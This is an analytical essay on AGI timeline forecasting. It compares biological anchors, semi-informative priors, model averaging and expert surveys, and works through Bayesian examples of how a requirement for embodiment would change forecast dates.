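Averaging protects a forecaster only against mistakes that the hypotheses don't share. Cotra's anchors differed by 13 orders of magnitude on how much computation AGI needs, but they all used similar assumptions about how fast algorithms would improve, so no choice of weights could have corrected that error. Her forecast looked very broad, but it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had complained that she used single values for such inputs instead of distributions.

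The anchors all omit any need for a body. Each is a quantity of computation, and none requires an AI to spend time in the physical world. The report seems to come closest to addressing bodies in a passing remark, quoted by Alexander, that progress might have to happen separately in "vision and language and motor control". Cotra offered this as a reason why algorithms might improve more slowly.

The creatures covered by the evolution anchor all had bodies, but the anchor counts only the computation in their nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate their surroundings. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem. Ignoring the surroundings is reasonable if an AI learns from stored text or a simple Atari game, but much harder to defend if it has to evolve in a rich simulated environment. People who use the evolution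 anchor as an upper limit on the computation AGI could require may therefore have set the limit too low.

A forecaster should keep the existing anchors, work out the dates with and without a bodily requirement, and average the two forecasts, weighted by the probability that intelligence needs a body. Adding the body as a seventh anchor would be a mistake, because the anchors are alternatives to one another, and an AI could need both a brain-sized network and a body.

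### A forecast from failure alone

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy takes almost the opposite approach to Cotra's. He asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into the field and that it hadn't produced AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

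One classic answer is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in each of n years, the rule puts its chance in the next year at 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, that chance is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that under this rule the founders of the field, starting at n = 0, would have had to expect a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

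Davidson replaced that starting chance with a more sensible one, about 1 in 300 for the first year, based on how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical problems had taken. After n years of failure the chance is 1/(300 + n), so 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364. This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses little information beyond some common sense.

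Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in total research counts as an attempt at AGI, the chance by 2036 rises to 8%, and if each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation counts as an attempt, it rises to 15%. He gave the three versions a weight of 30% each and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The plain weighted average is 8.1%. He also adjusted the weights for how well each version had predicted the failure to build AGI so far, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

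Davidson's forecast has no term for a body either, but one could be added. In one extension, researchers must reach several separate goals before they have AGI, each with its own prior, and bodily experience could be one of those goals. Davidson found that requiring several goals lowers the chance of AGI in the first decades of research but makes little difference to the chance by 2036, because the model doesn't assume anything about how many goals researchers have already reached. Someone who thinks AI has mastered language and reasoning and lacks only physical experience is therefore relying on knowledge of AI's progress that the model can't use.

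### Weights on whole models

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI averaged the models. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right. The table shows the average weight they gave each model.

| Model | What it projects | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years and effort without success | 28% | 11% | 20% |
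| Phase transitions | How often the economy shifts to much faster growth | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights | The share of necessary discoveries already made | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning and simulating a human brain | 3% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted average | | | 27% | 54% |

None of these models has a term for embodiment. (Whole brain emulation would get around a need for a body, because the copied brain would already have grown up in one.) The average has a median of 2089 and doesn't reach a 90% probability of AGI until 3022. Epoch suggests that the very late dates mostly represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Those could include futures in which AGI needs a body.

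The staff's weights on the biological anchors ranged from 14% to 83%. Given the chances in the table, a weight of 14% implies about a 16% chance of AGI by 2050, and a weight of 83% implies about 41%.

Epoch justifies the averaging by the law of total probability, treating each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions are true. That works if exactly one of the models is right. Cotra's anchors come close to this, because AGI can't need both 10^28 and 10^41 operations. A reviewer, David Roodman, seemed uneasy about giving probabilities to conflicting accounts. Commenters on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* replied that the anchors were rival hypotheses, and that Cotra had never meant each one as a complete forecast.

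Whole models differ from anchors in that some, like Davidson's semi-informative prior, don't describe how AGI works and so can't be the true account of it. Davidson offered his prior as a starting point for forecasters to update with other evidence. A forecaster who knows the computing trends but gives 28% of the weight to a calculation that leaves them out partly disregards that evidence. This probably helps explain why Epoch's average now looks so late.

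A commenter on Cotra's post also objected to people taking the midpoint between a date from her model and one from economic growth. The commenter thought they should adapt her model instead, even if they disagreed with it. Someone who believes data is the real bottleneck, for example, can assume a much larger requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. A forecaster who thinks AI needs physical experience could do the same with hours of robot data. That would be harder than picking a midpoint, but it would force the forecaster to say how much experience AI needs and how fast companies are collecting it.

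### Two ways to average

Epoch's review also covered five judgement-based forecasts, including those from a survey of researchers, Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Epoch averaged these using a different method, and warned that the choice of method changes the result even more than the choice of weights.

If one forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by some year and another gives it 1%, their linear average is the sum divided by two, or 25.5%. The geometric average uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 1% chance is odds of 1/99. The square root of their product is about 0.1, which is about a 9% chance. With unequal weights, the geometric average raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying them.

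The geometric average gives much more influence to a forecast that is close to 0% or 100%. If the second forecast had been exactly zero, the geometric average would have been zero too, however confident the first forecaster was.

For one person who is unsure whether AGI needs a body, only the linear average is correct, since it gives the mixture already described. In the earlier example, with a 30% credence, the mixture puts the chance of AGI within two years at 11%, while the geometric average puts it at 6%. The geometric average also removes most of the right tail that the necessity claim should add, lowering the chance of a wait of more than 50 years from 5% to 1.5% and the 90th percentile from 33 years to 23.

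People disagree about how to combine different forecasts. Epoch argued that experts have already taken everything they know into account, so a forecaster should pool their information using forecasting best practices, which it took to mean the geometric average. Its judgement-based average gave a 57% chance by 2050, with a median of 2045 and a 90th percentile of 2107.

A good mathematical argument supports Epoch's side. If all the experts agree that a new piece of evidence doubles the odds, the geometric average of their odds doubles too, but the odds implied by the linear average of their probabilities generally don't. Howerton and colleagues also found that linear averages of well-calibrated forecasts are too spread out, which is another reason for caution about using them here. But someone who says 0.1% out of stubbornness can drag a geometric average down a very long way.

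Toby Ord prefers, or at least accepts, the linear average. In his essay for Forethought, he presents 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch whose dates are much later, and says a mixture of the three would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

As with Howerton and colleagues' epidemic forecasts, the best way to average AGI forecasts may depend on why they differ. If one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060 because only the second thinks it needs a body, a reader who can't tell who is right should average linearly. If the dates differ only because the experts guessed different growth rates, the geometric average makes more sense. Published forecasts seldom give enough detail to tell why they differ.

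Averaging doesn't always produce a broad forecast. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combined three ways of predicting the Automated Coder in a weighted mixture, and with Kokotajlo's settings all three gave nearly the same date. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But all three methods assume that present trends will continue without any bodily experience, so their agreement is little evidence of whether a body is needed.

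### How late the late dates are

Ord thinks everyone should have "broad timelines" for AGI. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Choosing one means assuming that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. His second reason is that the experts' own forecasts are broad, including those of people known for expecting AGI soon.

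Kokotajlo is his main example. As Ord reports it, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears all this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five. (Kokotajlo has moved his dates earlier since.)

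Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress, so his dates aren't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's.

Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions both have a fatter right tail than a lognormal. Ord's median wait is 12 years, four times his 10th percentile of 3 years. A lognormal with those values would have its 90th percentile at four times the median, or 48 years, but Ord's is 100. The same calculation for Kokotajlo gives 16 years, but his 90th percentile is more than 24. A mixture that includes a much slower case would produce this kind of shape, although neither forecaster is reported to have built his distribution that way.

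In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it could arrive after 2034 if AI has trouble with memory and continuous learning, if computing power grows more slowly after about 2028, or if today's systems are unsuited to jobs in some way that their other faults are hiding.

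His reasons for dates after 2045 are different and much vaguer. He says he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and he admits to overapplying the rule of thumb that nothing ever happens. He also wants to leave room for intelligent people who think AI will develop like an ordinary technology. So he gives a quarter of his probability to these dates without naming a particular obstacle. Many people arrive at late dates this way, but it makes it hard to tell whether he has already allowed for the possibility that intelligence needs a body.

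### How much of the tail a body could explain

The table gives a rough calculation of how much of each of these forecasts the necessity claim would account for. For the case where a body is needed, it uses first the 20-year median wait from the earlier example, then a wait of 174 years, which corresponds to Brooks's date of 2200. The spread is 0.9 throughout.

| Late dates | Forecaster's total probability | From a 10% credence, 20-year median | From a 30% credence, 20-year median | From a 10% credence, 174-year median |
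|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, after 2045 | 25% | 5 points | 16 points | 10 points |
| Kokotajlo, after 2050 | At least 10% | 4 points | 13 points | 10 points |
| Ord, more than 100 years away | 10% | 0.4 points | 1 point | 7 points |

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the claim that intelligence needs a body, and expects a median of 20 years to AGI if the claim is true, that alone puts 13 percentage points of probability after 2050. This is most of the probability Alexander gives to late dates. Anyone who holds that view and copies Kokotajlo's forecast should check that it leaves enough probability after 2050.

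This version of the claim can't explain the last 10% of Ord's forecast, because even someone certain that AGI needs a body would expect only about a 4% chance of waiting more than 100 years. But a credence of about 10% in a delay as long as Brooks's date implies would account for nearly all the difference between Ord's tail and the lognormal one. The bodily requirement therefore can't justify a tail that reaches into the next century unless there is also a reason to expect an extremely long delay.

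### Counting the body once

A forecast with a wide tail may already allow for the possibility that intelligence needs a body, and so might Halstead's cut for unknown unknowns. Adding a separate term for that possibility can therefore count it twice.

Suppose a forecaster starts with Alexander's 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045, then decides there is a 20% chance that AGI needs a body, with a median wait of 20 years if it does. If a body is needed, the chance of a date after 2045 is about 52%. If Alexander's 25% applies only to a world where no body is needed, the combined chance is 30%. But if he already allowed for the possibility that a body is needed, the total should stay at 25%. The chance for a world where no body is needed then has to fall to 18%, because 80% of 18% plus 20% of 52% is about 25%.

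Forecasters can find out which treatment is right by asking how their forecast would change if they learned for certain that AGI doesn't need a body. If their probability of AGI arriving after 2045 would drop from 25% to 18%, the tail already included the claim in full. If it would stay at 25%, the tail didn't include the claim, and the total should rise to 30%. Many people's answers will fall between 18% and 25%, and whatever number they give is the one to use for the case where AGI doesn't need a body.

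This is harder to do with somebody else's forecast. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* has the same problem as Lifland's general allowance. He changed the weights on Cotra's anchors until the final curve also reflected wars, pandemics, economic trouble and "unknown unknowns", none of which her model includes. He told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the curve.

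The opposite mistake is to assume that a small leftover share covers every remaining possibility. Cotra gave "none of these" 10%, which had to cover every way in which all her anchors could be far too low. A reader with a 30% credence in the necessity claim can't treat that 10% as enough unless they think that, in most of the worlds where AI needs a body, it could get the experience it needs within the computing budgets she considered. That might be true of a simulated body that takes little compute, but it is hard to believe of a robot that has to learn in real time, since adding chips doesn't speed up physical events.

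### Whether breadth is an excuse

A forecast that runs from 3 years to 100 is very hard to prove wrong, and critics can reasonably suspect that its author has declined to judge the evidence. If one expert has a good argument and another has a bad one, giving both a share of the probability ignores that difference, even if it looks modest.

This criticism applies to parts of Ord's argument. Several of the forecasts he uses to show how much experts disagree date from 2022 or 2023, and he notes that Kokotajlo's dates have since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Old forecasts make the range look wider than it is among people who have seen the latest models. Differences in definition also widen it. Ord gives only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so his forecast is spread mostly over later dates. Cotra's forecast was too, and evidence since 2020 suggests it gave early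 dates too little probability.

Still, a broad forecast takes risks. If AGI arrives by 2030, a forecaster who gave that a 50% chance will have done much better than one who gave it 15%, even if the date fell inside the second forecaster's interval. Breadth is reasonable when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the cases, and Ord argues that for most people it doesn't.

Ord also rejects the most common use of uncertainty, which is to pick whichever date suits. He compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Experts tell the mayor there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, and the mayor carries on as if there will be none, because the experts consider that credible too. Ord thinks the mayor has to prepare for both outcomes. Waiting for the experts to agree won't work either, since they may not agree until the eruption starts.

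Alexander calls a similar error the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Critics of Cotra's report noticed that her model could be wrong and concluded that they didn't need to worry about AI arriving soon. Her model was wrong, but the error had made her dates too late.

The necessity claim can be misused in the same way. A government that doesn't want to prepare for AGI can point out that serious researchers think it needs a body, that robots are still clumsy, and that nobody can rule out a long delay. All of that may be true, but it only justifies giving a long delay some probability. An AI company's critics could also misuse the uncertainty by treating the claim as refuted because many forecasts don't mention it.

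Slow projects can still be worthwhile if AGI might arrive late. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a substantial effect. Since he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He says the same reasoning favours some other slow projects, such as founding a research field. Forecasters who give substantial weight to the claim that intelligence needs a body have a further reason to keep a few slow projects going, without cancelling any preparations for 2027.

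## How much probability the claim deserves, and how it should change

The 30% credence in the examples so far is only an illustration. Forecasters can base a better starting figure on what experts believe and how good their arguments are. They then have to decide how much to change it when AI succeeds at something new, or when years pass without AGI.

### What experts say about bodies

Hardly anyone has surveyed researchers on whether AGI needs a body. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) came close in *How Long Till Human-Level AI*, which reports a survey of 21 people at an AGI conference in March 2009. "A few" were very optimistic about robotics as the right path to AGI in the fairly near term, while the rest thought robotics was probably not necessary. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the questionnaire also asked whether the first AGIs would have a physical, virtual or minimal body,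 so some who saw no need for robots may still have expected a simulated body.

The group was small, and six of the 21 were PhD students. AI Impacts also suspects that people who attend such a conference are unusually optimistic about when AGI will come, which could make them less inclined to believe in a requirement that delays it. On one milestone, though, they were too cautious. Their median date for a machine that passes the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, was 2040. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which LLMs passed one. (Some of the 2009 participants had an hour-long conversation in mind, which is harder than a short one.)

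In a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, respondents could choose any number of research approaches that they thought might contribute most to human-level AI. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom report that 34.9% of the 170 responses included "embodied systems" but only 4.1% included robotics. At least 88% of the people who chose embodied systems therefore didn't choose robotics, so they may have been thinking of simulated bodies. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between favouring embodied systems and expecting human-level AI later.

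No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked whether AGI needs a body. The closest is a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 31% chose to answer the questions on embodied AI. Three-quarters of those who did agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Only 20% said robots are essential to research on embodied AI, while another 52% called them useful. People who work on robots were probably more likely to answer these questions, and embodiment can be important for research without being necessary for AGI. Even the report's chapter on embodied AI, which takes the idea very seriously, says that a body is "not strictly necessary" for learning cause and effect.

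In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That figure doesn't measure belief in the necessity claim, because respondents could equally think that AI needs memory, better reasoning or something nobody has thought of.

Experts' views of the claim may also depend on which country they come from. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *China's Embodied AI* that China treats embodied AI as a critical path to AGI and supports it with government backing, while many scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe consider LLMs the most promising path. A survey of mostly Western researchers would miss much of this disagreement. But Hannas and colleagues also say that China has commercial reasons for building robots, and that its idea of embodiment includes virtual bodies. China's heavy investment in embodied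 AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it has ruled out other paths to AGI.

Most of the evidence that bodies matter comes from studies of people and animals. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but argues that intelligence in general shouldn't be tied to a particular kind of body. That seems right, and it explains why few researchers say that AGI requires embodiment even though many care about it.

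If "a few" of the 21 people in 2009 means three or four, they made up 14% to 19% of the group. That share is a reasonable starting point for estimating the probability if you can't tell which side is right. The later surveys and the Chinese view justify going somewhat higher. Before the 2026 results, a fair credence that AGI needs at least a simulated body would have been between 10% and 30%. The claim that it needs a physical robot deserved less, probably under 10%.

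### How far a result should move the credence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts as evidence. Here it is the probability of the result if the necessity claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. For example, a result with a 60% chance of happening if AGI doesn't need a body, and a 30% chance if it does, has a likelihood ratio of 2.

The ratio applies to odds. A credence of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and the rule is:

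new odds = old odds ÷ likelihood ratio

A ratio of 2 lowers a credence of 30% to about 18%, because odds of 3 to 7 become 3 to 14. A ratio of 10 would lower the same 30% to about 4%. A ratio below 1 raises the credence, because the result is then more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

If people who think AGI needs a body expected a result just as much as everyone else did, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays the same, however impressive the result is.

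### What AI has achieved without a body

Some versions of the necessity claim predict much more than others. On a broad version, an AI without a body can never become very good at reasoning of any kind, including mathematics. On a narrower version it can reason well, but it will always be poor at perception and at understanding physical things. The narrow version still rules out AGI, because many mental tasks depend on those abilities, such as reading an X-ray or judging whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase. (If the claim covers only physical skill, such as actually carrying the sofa, it has no bearing on cognitive AGI.)

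On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

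Claude has never had a body, so this is very hard to reconcile with the broad version. A defender could point out that Claude worked with Alpöge, who does have one. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But an AI that can't reason properly shouldn't be able to make a crucial suggestion in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's involvement weakens the evidence only a little.

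The proof hardly changes the probability of the narrow version. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes mathematics and logic as closed worlds with explicit rules, so a system can master them without learning anything through senses or movement. It also argues that people who think reasoning requires a model of the world are confusing the information a system has with the computation it performs. If so, an AI could reason very well and still know too little about the physical world, which is the narrow version of the claim.

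Older results bear on Fellous and colleagues' idea that an agent comes to understand its surroundings by exploring them. Ma and Narayanan cite work in which LLMs did significantly better once they could use software tools and see the results. They think that interaction is essential for learning about causes but that the environment doesn't have to be physical. Still, software is more orderly than a physical setting such as a kitchen, so these results are less informative about the narrow version of the claim.

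Tests of perception and physical understanding would provide better evidence about the claim. If AI did much worse with pictures than with text, that would fit the narrow version, but there could be a more mundane explanation, such as developers putting less work into images. If better training on ordinary pictures fixed the mistakes, AI wouldn't need a robot body to overcome them.

Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but they say that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. The concession does little to weaken their argument, given how they define intelligence. It matters more for forecasts of AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, because some of those tasks depend on a feel for how objects behave.

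### A worked revision

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave the broad version 10% and the narrow version 20%, leaving 70% for AGI needing no body. The table shows how the Riemann proof changes the probability of each version. The ratios are illustrative guesses, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| | No body needed | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
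| Credence at the start of 2026 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Ratio for the Riemann proof | – | 1.25 | 10 |
| Credence afterwards | 80.5% | 18.4% | 1.1% |

Each ratio compares one version of the claim with the case where AGI needs no body. To get the last row, the forecaster divides 20 by 1.25 and 10 by 10, which gives 16 and 1, and leaves 70 unchanged. These three numbers add up to 87, so the forecaster divides each by 87 to get percentages.

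The probability of the broad version of the claim has fallen almost to zero, while that of the narrow version has barely changed. Their combined probability has fallen from 30% to about 20%. In the earlier two-case example, that drop would shorten the median wait for AGI from 7.2 years to 6.2, and the 90th percentile from 33 years to 26.

The exact ratio for the broad version matters little, because that version's probability is already so low. If the ratio were 100 instead of 10, the total would only fall to about 19%. Evidence about perception could matter much more. Suppose a test then found that AI was far worse with pictures than with text, and the forecaster thought this result three times as likely under the narrow version as it would be if AGI needed no body. The probability of the narrow version would rise from 18% to about 40%. So the forecaster should spend less time on the proof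 and more time finding out how well AI understands pictures.

A result also has to be new to the forecaster to change the probability. Someone who first chose 30% in December 2026, after reading about the proof, has presumably already taken it into account, so applying the ratios would count it twice.

Similar results also overlap as evidence. Williams notes that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the great open problems in mathematics, in September. Anyone who lowered their credence then had less reason to be surprised in November, so the second proof should get a smaller likelihood ratio than it would have had by itself. Otherwise a forecaster could lower the probability of the broad version to one in a billion by treating each new theorem as independent evidence.

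### What waiting does

The claim that intelligence needs a body can also become more probable without any new argument or experiment. A year without AGI is more likely if AGI needs a body than if it doesn't, so each such year is slight evidence for the claim.

Using the same symbols as before, F1(t) is the chance of AGI by year t if it needs a body and F0(t) is the chance if it doesn't. If AGI hasn't arrived by year t, the new credence is:

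p(t) = p × (1 − F1(t)) / [p × (1 − F1(t)) + (1 − p) × (1 − F0(t))]

The fraction divides the probability that AGI needs a body and hasn't arrived by the total probability that it hasn't arrived, whether or not it needs a body.

In the two-case example, the median time to AGI is 20 years if it needs a body and 5 years if it doesn't. The chance that AGI takes more than five years is 94% in the first case and 50% in the second. If five years pass without AGI, a 30% credence that it needs a body rises to 0.3 × 94% divided by (0.3 × 94% + 0.7 × 50%), or about 45%.

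| Years without AGI | Chance of this if AGI needs no body | Chance of this if it needs one | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 85% | 99% | 34% |
| 5 | 50% | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 60% |
| 20 | 6% | 50% | 78% |

The first two years without AGI make little difference because AGI would often take longer than that even if it needed no body. Five years without AGI would undo the revision in the worked example, raising the credence from about 20% back to just over 30%.

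The expected date also gets later with each year that passes without AGI. At the start, the median wait is 7.2 years. After five years without AGI, the median remaining wait is about 7.6 years, and after ten years it is nearly 10. A forecaster whose dates keep slipping like this isn't necessarily being evasive, because their original forecast may have allowed for it.

People who expect AGI very soon can learn the most from waiting. For a forecaster whose median is 18 months if AGI needs no body and 16.5 years if it does, two years without AGI would raise a 30% credence that it needs a body to 53%, and five years would raise it to 81%. Someone who finds those figures absurdly high probably doesn't really believe the 18-month median, or thinks something other than the lack of a body could hold AI back.

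That second possibility matters because the formula raises the claim's probability after any delay that was unlikely under the body-not-needed forecast, whatever caused it. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a missing body, 30% to some other obstacle with the same 20-year median, such as AI's trouble with learning continually, and 40% to neither. After ten years without AGI, the probabilities of a missing body and of the other obstacle each rise to 42%, whereas the probability of a missing body rose to 60% when it was the only slow case considered.

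A delay in reaching AGI may not be evidence that intelligence needs a body if the delay has another known cause. If governments banned large training runs in 2027 and kept the ban for ten years, we would not expect AGI in that time, whether or not intelligence needs a body.

The length of the delay makes little difference. If needing a body puts the median time to AGI at 20 years, ten years without AGI would raise the credence in the claim from 30% to 60%. If the median is 174 years, to match Brooks's date of 2200, the credence would rise to 66%. AGI is unlikely to arrive within ten years under either median, so its absence does little to distinguish them.

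### Whether anyone can test the claim

Critics can object that defenders of the claim revise it whenever AI contradicts it. On this view, defenders first said that a machine without a body couldn't reason, then that it could reason but not discover anything, and now that it can prove great theorems but will never understand the physical world. The distinction Fellous and colleagues draw between "simulated" and "actual" general intelligence is open to the same objection, since defenders could narrow the meaning of "actual" whenever AI does something new.

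Defenders can fairly reply that researchers are supposed to narrow a claim when part of it fails. Someone who used to think all reasoning required a body, and now thinks only physical understanding does, has learned something. Some defenders also started with a narrower claim. LeCun already expected LLMs to do well at mathematics, so the Riemann proof doesn't count against his view.

The reply works only if the forecaster doesn't transfer the broad version's probability to the narrow one. In the worked revision, the narrow version started at 20% and ended at about 18%. It would be cheating to add the nine points that the broad version lost, as though the believers had meant the narrow version all along. A forecaster who gave the narrow version no probability in January can't give it 30% in December merely because the broad one failed.

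Someone who thinks AI needs only more data and computing power can also move their predictions, by saying after any failure that the next model will be bigger. The formula for waiting requires them, too, to count repeated failures as evidence against their view.

The distinction between simulated and actual intelligence may be testable. Fellous and colleagues complain that even the best language models remain fragile, and that small changes which wouldn't trouble a person can throw them off. Researchers can measure this fragility. If it is what separates simulated from actual intelligence, then a model without a body that was as hard to throw off as a person would be strong evidence against the claim.

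If the distinction never affects performance, it can't delay AGI, though it may still interest philosophers. A forecast that AI will match people across virtually all cognitive tasks comes true when AI does so, whether or not anybody considers its intelligence real.

Defenders and critics of the claim could settle much of this by writing down their likelihood ratios before a result comes in. Suppose they agree to check at the end of 2028 whether AI can answer questions about pictures as reliably as questions about text, without any training in a physical or simulated body. A forecaster might put the chance of success at 60% if AGI needs no body and 20% if it does. Success would then be three times as likely if the claim is false, so it would lower a 20% credence in the claim to about 8%. Failure would have a 40% chance if the claim is false and an 80% chance if it is true, so it would raise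 the same 20% credence to about 33%.

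## How long the delay would be if the claim were true

A forecaster who has settled on a credence still needs dates for the case where AGI does require a body. The worked example assumed a 15-year delay for illustration, but nobody has measured the real delay. Forecasters can estimate it roughly by comparing forecasts with and without a robot, by treating a body as extra computing power, or by asking how soon robots will be good enough or how long a machine would take to grow up. The estimates range from a few months to about 20 years, partly because each method measures something slightly different.

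### Forecasts with and without a robot

Metaculus runs two questions about when AGI will arrive. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) requires a machine that can assemble a model car, while *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires no robotics. Subtracting one median from the other seems to offer an easy estimate of how much time a body adds.

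| Date of the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6.2 years |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The gap fell by almost half in a year, almost entirely because the general-AI median moved earlier. By early December 2026 that median had moved again, to 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The key factors that forecasters had listed beside it included the AI Futures Project's November update, which is about AI research rather than robots. An estimate that changes this much can't be very precise.

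The questions also differ in much more than the model car. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, copies the conditions of the general question. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send pictures and sound and are trying to identify it as a machine. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A single system must do all of this, and it should be able to talk about the car while building it.

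The weakly general question requires success at an easier, text-based Turing test, puzzles about what pronouns refer to, a school mathematics exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also have trained on fewer than ten copies of the mathematics exam. Models trained on much of the internet may struggle to meet this condition, which could delay the date for weakly general AI for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The three-year gap would then be too small. But the harder Turing test could make it too large, so it's unclear whether to adjust the gap up or down.

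The gap between two median arrival dates can also differ from the median delay. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Weakly general AI arrives in year 1 and general AI in year 2 in the first future, in years 3 and 13 in the second, and in years 9 and 10 in the third. The median arrival dates are year 3 and year 10, which are seven years apart, but the median delay is one year. The gap between mean arrival dates does equal the mean delay (four years here), but Metaculus publishes medians.

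The real forecasts show that the choice of percentile matters. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus had the two questions a year and a half apart at the 25th percentile and seven years apart at the 75th. (The 25th percentile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed, so some forecasters either thought such a system existed or hadn't updated.)

Even if the subtraction were exact, the Metaculus gap would measure only how much later AGI arrives when its definition includes robotics, not how much later AI would master desk work if intelligence needed a body. The gap is still useful as a crowd's rough estimate that dexterous robots will arrive about three years after capable software.

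### A body as extra computing power

If AGI needs only a simulated body, the main cost may be computation. Developers would have to simulate a world as well as train a mind in it. If that takes M times as much computation, and the computation developers can afford grows g-fold every year, the delay is:

delay in years = log(M) ÷ log(g)

If a body required 100 times more computation, and training computation grew 4 times a year, AGI would be delayed by 3.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computation for training the leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which would shorten the delay to 2.9 years.

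That growth rate may not last. Companies have been using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer, but training time is close to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The leading models should reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, and the delay for a hundredfold increase would be 3.6 years.

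The top companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that once they hold most of that supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If investors lost patience and spending stopped growing, the only remaining source of growth would be better chips, which provide 49% more computing power per dollar each year.

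| Extra computation for a body | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 10.1 years | 23 years |

Better algorithms would shorten all of these. When Epoch checked Cotra's forecast, it measured 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computing power. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about two years.

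The figure of 100 is made up, because nobody knows how detailed a simulated world has to be before an AI can learn from it what a child learns from a real one. A world of rigid blocks takes little compute to simulate, but one with wet cloth, soup and other people in it could take almost any amount. Still, being wrong by a factor of ten changes the delay by only a year and a half at the present growth rate.

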